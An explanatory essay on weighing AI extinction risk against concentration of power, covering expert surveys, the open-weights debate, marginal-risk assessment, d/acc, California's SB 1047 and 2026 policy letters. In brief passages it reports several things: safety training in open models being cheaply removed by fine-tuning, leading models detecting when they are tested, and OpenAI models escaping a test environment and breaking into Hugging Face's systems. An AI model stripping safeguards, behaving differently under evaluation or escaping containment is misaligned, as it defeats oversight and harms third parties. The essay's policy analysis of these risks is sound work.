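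The survey did include one trade-off. Respondents gave the highest risk of catastrophe they would accept to maintain American leadership in AI, and 61% of those who also estimated the actual risk put it at or above their limit. That figure includes people who thought the risk was exactly at their limit, so the share who thought the United States was taking too much risk may be lower. This trade-off also differs from the one between extinction and tyranny, although some respondents may have valued American leadership because they feared that an authoritarian rival would otherwise dominate the world.

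When respondents ranked threats to national security, 72% put misuse by adversaries in their top three and 39% included people gradually ceding agency to AI. Officials naturally think about what an enemy might do with AI and may find it harder to see their own institutions as a threat. By contrast, one attendee at the Summit on Existential Security thought national security agencies would probably handle AI-enabled bioterrorism but were a likely source of authoritarian rule.

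Some of the practitioners worried that companies could shape policy for profit, because officials lacked the expertise to judge AI for themselves and had to rely on what the industry told them. A government in that position might struggle to supervise a single national project, even if it was formally in charge.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, funded the survey. Respondents answered before OpenAI disclosed on 21 July a security incident involving its own AI. Tkeshelashvili is sure that such incidents would have affected the results, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

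### Why the results differ

These surveys disagree less than they appear to, because their questions differ. One researcher could write that misinformation worries her most, include power centralisation when choosing three concerns from a list, and tell the organisers of a summit that human takeover needs more work, while also thinking that extinction would be far worse than any of these.

Survey results also depend on who takes part. Most AI researchers don't work on catastrophic risks, and many doubt that AGI is coming. Most of the summit's attendees had already accepted that such risks are serious, so they could debate which risks were getting too little attention.

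Expert surveys may mislead most when they ask about extinction and disempowerment together. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, half put the chance of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts how headlines presented this as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

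Some researchers objected to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the perspective of people who fear AI. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it is worth knowing whether researchers are concerned about existential risk and that at least one survey should ask. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking scientists for probabilities hides how uncertain they are and leaves no room for other ways of describing the danger.

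The summit's organisers also asked about both outcomes together, and attendees interpreted the question differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another would not have called an outcome disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future. It is unclear whether a permanent human dictator would count, because nearly everyone would have lost power but a human would still be in charge.

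Two people who give the same answer to such a question can therefore be worried mainly about different outcomes. Suppose both say 25% and both count lasting human tyranny as disempowerment. One puts the risk of extinction at 20% and the risk of tyranny at 5%, and the other does the reverse. Both think central control would halve the risk of extinction and increase the risk of tyranny by half. For the first person, central control removes ten percentage points of extinction risk and adds 2.5 of tyranny risk, so it is the better choice unless tyranny is more than four times as bad as extinction. For the second, it removes 2.5 points and adds ten, so it is the better choice only if tyranny is less than a quarter as bad as extinction.

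## The dispute over releasing model weights

In a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, most AI researchers wanted advanced models to be open source. Lambert (2026) explains in *Open Language Models* that a model is strictly open source only if its training data and code are published as well as its weights. The dispute is mostly about weights, because a person who has them can use and alter a model even without being able to rebuild it from scratch.

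### What changes when a developer releases weights

A closed model runs on computers that its developer controls, and customers send it requests over the internet. The developer can check who the customers are, screen requests and answers with a second AI system, and ban suspicious accounts. It has usually also trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. If the developer publishes the weights, people can run their own copies, which keep that training but lack the developer's other safeguards.

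Refusals are also easy to remove. A user can fine-tune the model by training it a little more on examples of the behaviour they want. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat this way, using one chip and less than $200. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model learns less of it, but a determined user can add some of it back. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it is unclear how effective safeguards for open-weight models will ultimately be.

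The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that nobody can recall published weights or ensure that every copy gets safety updates. Withdrawing a closed model takes a single decision. In June 2026, the US government switched off Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*. Both sides can use this example, because a government that can stop a dangerous model can also cut off everyone who relies on a harmless one.

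Anyone can download a model once its weights are released, but people differ in their ability to run it. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model in Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 1.1 terabytes of memory at one byte each. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so one copy needs at least 14 chips, which would cost roughly $440,000 at the 2025 price given in MIRI's *Summary*. A company with 100,000 such chips could run about 7,000 copies. Other people can rent chips or run smaller, weaker models.

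Some uses of an AI model require running far more copies than others. One copy might be enough to find a flaw in a hospital's software, but not to keep up with a government that ran thousands of copies as a research staff. Open weights could therefore do more to help small groups cause harm than to help the public resist a would-be ruler.

People can still benefit from open weights without owning chips. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, according to *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026). Moonshot planned to publish the weights within days, which would let other organisations host the model. When several companies host the same model, users can leave one that overcharges or spies on them. That limits the developer's power, although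 most hosts will be companies with large data centres.

Open weights can help rulers too. A government can adapt an open model for mass surveillance, and the developer cannot deny or revoke its access.

### OpenAI's early emails

OpenAI's founders worried about both dangers and changed their minds about openness. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Sam Altman told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. OpenAI launched that December as a nonprofit that would share its research.

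Within weeks, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever was arguing that it should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI. Musk had forwarded a message linking to "Should AI Be Open?", an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, and Sutskever took up the essay's central worry in his reply of January 2016. If AI improved very suddenly, and if unsafe AI was easier to build than safe AI, then publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever argued that the "open" in OpenAI's name would mean that everyone shared in the benefits, and that OpenAI could keep the science to itself. For the time being he favoured sharing the science, partly because it helped with recruitment.

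By 2017 OpenAI's founders were worried that one of them could become a dictator. OpenAI later explained that they had realised they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and they were negotiating a new company structure that could raise the money. In September Sutskever told Musk in an email that the proposed terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Futurism's *The goal of OpenAI is to make the future good* quotes the email, which says that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever wanted to prevent this with a different company structure, and didn't propose publishing the AGI so that everyone would have it.

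Sutskever seems to have feared both extinction and dictatorship throughout. He changed his view of openness because of an argument about what publication would do if AI improved suddenly. The emails can't show how much commercial motives also mattered, since a company that needs billions of dollars has reason to keep its best product private. OpenAI later withheld the weights of its leading models, though it published those of a weaker one, gpt-oss, in August 2025.

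### The arguments of 2023

When governments began to consider licensing developers of powerful AI, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, argued against it in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He thought strict licensing and surveillance would probably be ineffective or backfire by concentrating power.

Howard argued that a general-purpose model, like a computer, has too many uses for anyone to guarantee that all of them are safe. A regulator who wanted such a guarantee would have to control who has the full model. Licensed companies and their government supervisors would have it, while everyone else would get a restricted service. As AI became more powerful, those with full access would gain a greater advantage, and others would have more reason to seize the model. Howard preferred to regulate harmful uses and let many people work on defences.

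The same disagreement came up on the newsletter of Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI. Mowshowitz argued that open-weight models are unsafe because nobody can recall them after release and users can easily unlock all their capabilities. A reader replied that every model already has open weights for the "oligarchs" who own it. The reader had a point about who holds power, but a few owners whom regulators can watch pose a different kind of danger from millions of unknown users.

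Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further than Howard. He regarded extinction scenarios as far-fetched, and in October 2023 he told Max Tegmark that campaigning about them would lead to a few companies controlling AI. He expected people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and thought it would be dangerous for culture and democracy if a handful of companies ran them all. Today, companies that defend open weights tend to make a more commercial case. Microsoft (2026), for example, emphasises wider access, competition and customers' control over the technology they use.

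In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accepted that openness had brought large benefits. But they argued that the dangers of some models likely to arrive soon could outweigh those benefits, and that developers should not release such models, at least at first. Developers who wait can still release a model later, but they can't take it back once it is out. Seger and colleagues also thought that society could get many of the benefits in other ways, such as giving outside researchers special access, releasing models in stages, and letting more people take part in decisions about AI.

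These alternatives work only with the developer's permission. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly left Britain's AI Security Institute out of pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, the first time the institute had missed such tests of an Anthropic model (Kelly 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The institute would not have needed anyone's permission to study an open-weight model.

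### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights is the harm that release adds beyond what people can already do with closed models and other technology. For example, an open-weight model that can explain how to make a poison adds little danger if the instructions are already in every library. By January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, there was broad agreement that openness should be judged by its marginal risk.

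Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a six-step procedure, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. Suppose the worry is that criminals will use a model to break into hospital computers. The procedure then works like this:

1. Specify the threat, including who the attackers are and what they would do with the model.
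2. Estimate how much of this crime would happen without open models.
3. Work out how well existing defences would cope without open models.
4. Look for evidence of how much additional harm the release would cause.
5. Ask how hard it would be for hospitals to defend themselves against that additional harm.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier work on dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons was not good enough to establish the marginal risk. People often cite this finding in favour of openness, but it does not show that the risk is low.

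The answer also depends on the baseline. Suppose criminals have a 4% chance of causing some disaster with existing tools, and a new release would raise this to 4.5%, a marginal risk of half a percentage point. If assessors of the next release count this one as an existing tool, their baseline will be 4.5%. Twenty releases that each add half a point would raise the chance to 14%, although each would look almost harmless. Kapoor and colleagues avoid this problem by using a baseline with no open models. Their baseline is the right one for a government deciding whether to allow open weights, but a company deciding whether to publish one more model may reasonably ask what that model adds to those already available.

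Comparing an open model's abilities with a closed model's can miss the danger that the open one adds, even if the two match on every test, because the closed model has screening and account checks that the open one lacks.

Assessing marginal risk is now widely accepted in principle but seldom done. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with the alternatives. A comparison on the day of release also misses the effects of later fine-tuning, and testing has become harder because leading models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. The framework recommends the most intensive checks for open models that surpass the best closed ones. The method is least useful for extinction because there are no past cases from which to estimate either the baseline risk or the risk that a release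 adds.

### Chinese open models and the restricted release of Mythos

The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on the index Raschka used to compare models. Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model on the market, scored 368. Raschka measured the lag from the day a publicly available closed model first scored at least 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had done 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models about four months behind American leaders, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

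These lags understate the advantage of the people inside a leading company, who may have had a stronger private model for some time. If they were planning a coup of the kind Forethought describes, their opponents would be using open models weaker than the best ones on sale, and might have far fewer chips to run them on.

The best open models are Chinese, so American restrictions on open weights would not affect them, but China could restrict them. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, but also for security and "controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the government has not decided how to balance the two. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reports that policy analysts warned China's rules might soon change. Existing copies would survive a crackdown but become increasingly outdated.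 The supply of new open models depends on a few companies and on governments that let them publish.

Anthropic chose nearly the opposite of open release for Claude Mythos Preview. From April 2026 it gave about 150 organisations access to the model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). It limited access because Mythos was so good at finding security flaws in software, according to the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). In June it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and kept Mythos restricted.

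The restriction gave defenders time to fix their software before criminals had an equally capable tool. It matches the staged release that Seger and colleagues proposed, and Forethought's advice to give defenders of critical systems powerful hacking tools first. How much time it gave them is uncertain. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, about seven months after the Mythos preview, and by Raschka's figures it scored higher than Fable 5 on a general index. But such an index is a poor measure of hacking ability, so Kimi may not be as dangerous as Mythos was.

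Restriction also meant that a private company chose the few organisations that could use a capability suited to both attack and defence. A hospital or small country that wasn't chosen couldn't use Mythos to check its own systems, and had to trust that the chosen organisations would use it only for defence. Though far from tyranny, the arrangement shows how a reasonable precaution against misuse can give one company a power that voters never granted it and cannot easily review.

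The advantage of having closed models ahead became clearer in December 2026, when eight technology companies and the US government urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption after advances in code-breaking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, argues that some capabilities AI discovers unexpectedly could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead. Such a lead is useful only if the people who have it warn everyone else.

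Anthropic denies wanting to ban open weights. It has proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, but Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, considers Anthropic's position a ban in effect. The proposal's effect would depend largely on what the tests measure. If a model had to be safe even after someone had removed its refusals, a closed model could pass through screening and account checks, but a strong open model might be unable to pass.

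### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin's *My techno-optimism*, which also reported his polls on monopoly and delay, proposes a way to avoid choosing between a free-for-all and a central controller. He calls it defensive acceleration, or d/acc, and argues that society should speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, preferring those that work without a central authority. Better ventilation and early detection of new viruses would make a pandemic less deadly whoever released the virus. Provably secure software would protect people from both criminals and governments. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, describes the essay as a synthesis of ideas that people often think are in tension.

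If defences became strong enough, open weights would be less dangerous and there would be less reason for central control. One objection is that many capabilities help attackers as well as defenders. A model that finds security flaws for engineers to fix can also find them for criminals. Another objection is that defences might come too late, since a government might need years to improve the ventilation of public buildings, while open models trail closed ones by months. And defences against viruses and hackers may not stop a misaligned superintelligence, which could look for a kind of attack nobody had prepared for.

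Buterin has partly accepted the last objection. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025) he suggested that, if milder measures were not enough, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Large AI chips would need weekly permission from several international bodies, and the permission would cover either all of the chips or none, so nobody could use the system to switch off a rival while continuing alone. This is still central control, and the controllers could threaten to stop everyone, but they would have much less scope for favouritism than with the remote switches in MIRI's draft treaty.

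Buterin's latest argument is with Scott Alexander, whose essay prompted Sutskever's email a decade earlier. Alexander wants to keep open what he calls Plan C, in which the companies that care most about safety race ahead, pause when AI becomes really dangerous, and use their lead to make it safe. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) objects that any company could adopt this plan, because every side believes it is the good side. He thinks the plan is in effect the same as an openly nationalist plan to win the race. He prefers rules that would still make the world better if everyone followed them.

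That objection doesn't settle whether one company deserves more trust than its rivals, and if one does, its lead might be worth having. Buterin's answer is to avoid relying on any company's good character. He wants to help more people defend themselves, broaden access to open weights, and split up model weights, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he also favours cryptographic checks and international oversight. He claims only medium confidence in any of this.

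### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, technologies that transform society over decades as organisations learn to use them. They oppose non-proliferation policies, which try to keep powerful models out of the wrong hands. They think such policies are hard to enforce and would leave society dependent on a few companies, so any failure of control would do more damage. They favour resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, for instance by securing critical software and protecting a free press.

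The approach shares d/acc's emphasis on defence but relies more on existing institutions. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, place it on a chart whose axes are how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects. Many AI executives, and some of their fiercest critics, take the power seriously but not the obstacles. People who mainly want to preserve existing professions and institutions do the reverse. The three want to take both seriously. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they think society needs protections besides alignment and non-proliferation.

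Extinction is the hardest case for people who rely on resilience, because nobody would be left to recover. Resilience can still help, but only if it stops a disaster before the damage becomes total, as when hospitals contain an outbreak. Institutions can also be slow to defend themselves. A criminal gang can start using a new model in a day, while a hospital may need months to update its software.

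Supporters of releasing weights can reply that attackers face obstacles too. Someone with instructions for a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and skill. Supporters also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with a checkable answer and its performance on open-ended ones. AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, but expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote in their first tests. This gap is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an attacker can easily check whether a break-in has worked.

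In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks that *AI as Normal Technology* is popular mainly because readers want it to be true, and that AI may be too different from earlier technologies for the comparison to hold. If AI could soon improve itself without human help, the decades electricity took to spread would be a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread.

### Values, probabilities and beliefs about release

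Most of these positions depend on predictions about AI, or about what releasing or withholding weights would do. Only a few include an explicit claim about values.

| Position | Mainly depends on | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever (2016): become less open as AI gets stronger | Beliefs about release, if AI improves suddenly | Slow progress, or safe AI proving as easy to build as unsafe AI |
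| Howard: don't license models | Beliefs about release, and a value placed on openness | Attackers gaining more from open models than defenders do |
| LeCun: keep AI open | A very low probability of extinction | Signs that capable AI escapes human control |
| Seger and colleagues: hold back the most dangerous models | The probability that such models arrive soon, and beliefs about release | Low marginal risk, or developers denying access to outsiders |
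| Buterin: strengthen defence and spread power | Beliefs about defence and about races, and a value placed on rules that everyone could follow | Attack staying easier than defence |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: build resilience | A low probability of sudden superintelligence, and beliefs about restriction | AI that overcomes the usual obstacles quickly |

None of them needs to claim that tyranny is worse than extinction, or the reverse. Suppose that releasing a model would lower the risk of lasting tyranny by two percentage points. If it raised extinction risk by only 0.1 points, release would be the better choice for anyone who thinks tyranny is more than 0.05 times as bad as extinction. If it raised extinction risk by three points, release would be better only for someone who thinks tyranny is more than 1.5 times as bad. A person who puts the ratio at 0.4 would agree with LeCun on the lower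 figure and with Seger on the higher one. (These numbers are invented.)

People whose predictions fall in between could still base their position on release on their values. If the added extinction risk were one percentage point, the threshold would be 0.5, and two people who agreed on every fact could reasonably disagree about release.

### Polls on open release

Pollsters have asked the public much more about testing and regulation than about open weights. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,690 American adults. In it, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% supported giving the federal government authority to block a risky system. For an open-weight model, a government would have to use that authority before the weights were published.

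The 80% may not all oppose open release. Many may have been thinking of a chatbot from a large company, and someone could want the government to block a few dangerous models and allow the rest to be open. In the same survey, 43% thought that regulations drafted by the industry mainly benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they mainly protect the public. Someone in the 43% might welcome open weights as a check on the companies, or might want a stronger regulator.

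The support for open source in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey is more direct evidence. However, the question did not mention any added risk, and researchers benefit professionally when they can study and modify other people's models.

A useful poll would explain that if a model's weights were released, anyone could download it, users could remove its safeguards, and nobody could recall it. It would also explain that withholding the weights would leave one company or government in charge of access. The poll could then give respondents different figures for how much release would change the risk of extinction and of lasting tyranny. If people's answers changed with the figures, their support for openness would depend on what they expected it to do. Those who favoured or opposed release whatever the figures would show a more basic preference about who should control AI.

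## Political alliances for and against restriction

People also show what they want from AI policy by the letters they sign, the bills they oppose and the candidates they fund. But organisers keep public statements short and vague to attract signatures, so people may sign the same statement for quite different reasons.

### Extinction and openness in 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, as well as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. No leader of Meta had signed, and IT Brew (2023) reported that LeCun had not signed either. CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon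 or from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models.

That autumn Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, organised the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which had a different emphasis. It conceded that people can abuse open models, but said that the same is true of proprietary ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. It warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power. LeCun signed this one, as did founders of Mistral and Hugging Face, which have a business reason to defend openness, and people with no obvious commercial stake, such as the journalist Maria Ressa. The statement eventually drew 1,821 signatures.

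A person could consistently sign both, because the first statement proposes no policy and the second accepts that AI is risky. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed both, but wrote in a blog post, *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, that he didn't expect AI to cause human extinction and saw it as a risk worth taking seriously but not panicking over. So signing a statement about extinction doesn't prove that the signatory fears it.

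### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models that cost over $100 million to train. The final version would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued a developer that failed to take reasonable care if its model then caused mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage.

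The forum post *Mozilla encourages Gavin Newsom to veto popular AI regulation bill* lists labour unions, AI safety advocates, Hollywood figures, and current and former employees of AI companies among the bill's supporters. Google, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. The supporters probably had different reasons. Hinton and Bengio feared a catastrophe, while Hollywood actors had gone on strike a year earlier, partly over studios' use of AI.

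Defenders of open weights objected that a developer can't shut down copies on other people's computers, and might be sued over what strangers did with a modified version. In response, Wiener amended the bill so that the duty to shut a model down would apply only to copies the developer controlled, and anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model would become responsible for the result. Later amendments dropped a proposed regulatory division and limited the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for several of these changes, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

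Mozilla still called for a veto. A developer could still have been liable for cheaper modifications, and the easiest way to avoid that risk was not to publish the weights.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He was disputing the bill's effectiveness, not arguing that freedom to publish was worth a greater risk of catastrophe.

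### Left and right in 2025

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which supported open models partly because they might become global standards and so increase American influence. The plan let developers decide whether to release a model. Anthropic backed the plan as a whole, Gizmodo reported, although the company worried more about powerful open models than most of its competitors did.

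That October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama. The statement's preamble mentions losses of freedom and civil liberties as well as possible extinction, so people with either fear could sign.

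The statement doesn't specify who would enforce the ban, so someone who distrusts world government could imagine Congress enforcing it, and someone who distrusts Congress could imagine a treaty. Some of these signers would probably not have signed a version that let the US and Chinese governments switch off chips remotely, as MIRI's draft treaty might.

### The letters of July 2026

The argument became more urgent in July 2026, when the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models, and OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. PPC Land mentions reports that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models.

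On 24 July a group of companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The companies argued that relying on a few closed models would give a few providers control of critical technology. Signatories included the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, cloud companies, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. The letter had 235 signatories by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

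Four days later, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow down automated AI development. The tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary, so signing did not mean wanting one immediately (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). On the first day, 1,134 employees signed (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and Willison counted 1,324 signatures by 2 August.

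Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) presents that month's letters and essays as competing views of what makes AI dangerous. In its account, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg feared that a few gatekeepers would control AI, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the employees feared that powerful AI would spread faster than anyone could contain it.

The two groups overlapped, though. OpenAI signed the companies' letter, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the employees' letter. These positions can be consistent, since someone can want developers to publish models well behind the best ones and also want governments to be able to slow the most advanced work.

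Amodei's reasons also don't fully match the Axios account. In a post for Anthropic three days after the companies' letter, he wrote that his main concern was an authoritarian government building better AI than the United States and using it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Misuse and misalignment came second. The best-known critic of powerful open-weight models is therefore most concerned about a form of lasting tyranny, mainly one imposed by a foreign state, whereas defenders of open weights more often fear American companies and officials.

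### Amodei, Sacks and the White House accord

In June 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for binding AI rules based on those for aircraft, with technical tests for the most powerful models. David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump, accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning it uses fear to win rules that its competitors would struggle to follow. Sacks says Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks's own side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

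Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones, for instance by exempting companies below a certain revenue. He added that people outside Silicon Valley often see regulation as a restraint on corporate power.

Amodei published an essay in September calling for slower development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly on the advice of the company that was winning. Some lawmakers wanted to go further than Amodei, with liability laws and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026). In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws took nearly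 the opposite position to Karpf and urged the companies to agree on a pace among themselves.

On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. All of them except Anthropic had signed the open-weights letter. All six could accept the accord because audits do not restrict who may build or publish a model, and perhaps also because a voluntary promise might delay a binding law.

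Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, then proposed legislation with five elements:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test and audit the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A "speed limit" would make a company wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
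- The government could block dangerous training, as part of controlling the overall pace of development.

The last element is a form of central control, though several companies would still compete. Amodei opposes a general pause because he thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, and Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture.

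### Current proposals that affect open weights

The main American proposals would affect open weights indirectly, through tests or emergency powers, rather than ban them. Amodei, for example, wants mandatory tests. A House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*), though it could not reach every downloaded copy. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The override could attract companies that dislike following different rules in each state, even if they also dislike the government's power to block models.

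Other measures favour American open models. In August the White House settled on voluntary government tests for the most capable closed models before release. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that open models made by American companies would be exempt. A month later Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

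Some people with no settled view of the danger may still oppose licences for publishing weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

### Spending on the midterm elections

Leading the Future, a political group that wants light national rules for AI, raised about $125 million in 2025. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among its main funders. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a Democrat who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, lead Public First Action. Both groups planned to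 back candidates from both parties.

After the November elections, the newsletter Transformer judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, though AI did not seem to decide many races. The results therefore show little about how voters weigh extinction against concentrated power. The donations show which policies the companies wanted but not why, since a donor could give the same money out of fear of catastrophe or to hamper a competitor.

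### Which beliefs make allies

Alliances tend to hold together over measures that reduce both dangers, and to break up over measures that reduce one by increasing the other. People who fear extinction support outside audits and legal liability because these might catch a dangerous model, while people who distrust AI companies support them because they restrain those companies. The headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) combines the two concerns by also mentioning the industry's "corruption".

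A licensing system could divide these allies because it might make the few licensed companies more powerful. A single state-run project would transfer control of AI from those companies to government officials, which would satisfy some of the companies' critics but alarm others.

| Possible allies | What they can agree on | What could divide them |
|---|---|---|
| People who fear extinction and people who distrust AI companies | Outside audits, legal liability | Licences for a few companies, or a state-run project |
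| People who fear extinction and people who fear Chinese dominance | Keeping advanced chips and model weights from China | A slowdown that costs the United States its lead |
| Libertarians and open-source developers | No licence needed to publish weights | Public money for open models |
| Open-source developers and companies that sell chips or computing power | Freedom to publish and host weights | Antitrust action against those companies |

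Mozilla's allies illustrate the last two rows. Its 2023 statement was signed by both a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which later funded the campaign for light regulation, and the head of the AI Now Institute, which campaigns to restrain large technology companies. The signatories acknowledged in the statement that they disagreed about how to manage and release open AI.

This account explains why groups can cooperate on one bill and fight over the next. But once a group's position is known, it is easy to attribute beliefs to the group that explain that position, so the account needs to do better than simpler explanations.

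### Commercial interest

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) argues that a company's business model can help predict its position. Nvidia benefits from any model that leads people to buy chips, while Anthropic sells access to models that only it controls. Self-interest could explain both companies' positions even if neither had a view about extinction or tyranny.

Commercial interest explains the positions of OpenAI and Google less well. They also offer mostly closed models, but they signed the open-weights letter and opposed SB 1047, even though a law that discouraged open releases would have hurt some of their competitors. There are commercial explanations for this too. Signing a letter takes little effort, both companies publish some weaker open models, and SB 1047 would have imposed costs on them. But if commercial interest can explain either position, it doesn't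 help much in predicting which one a company will take.

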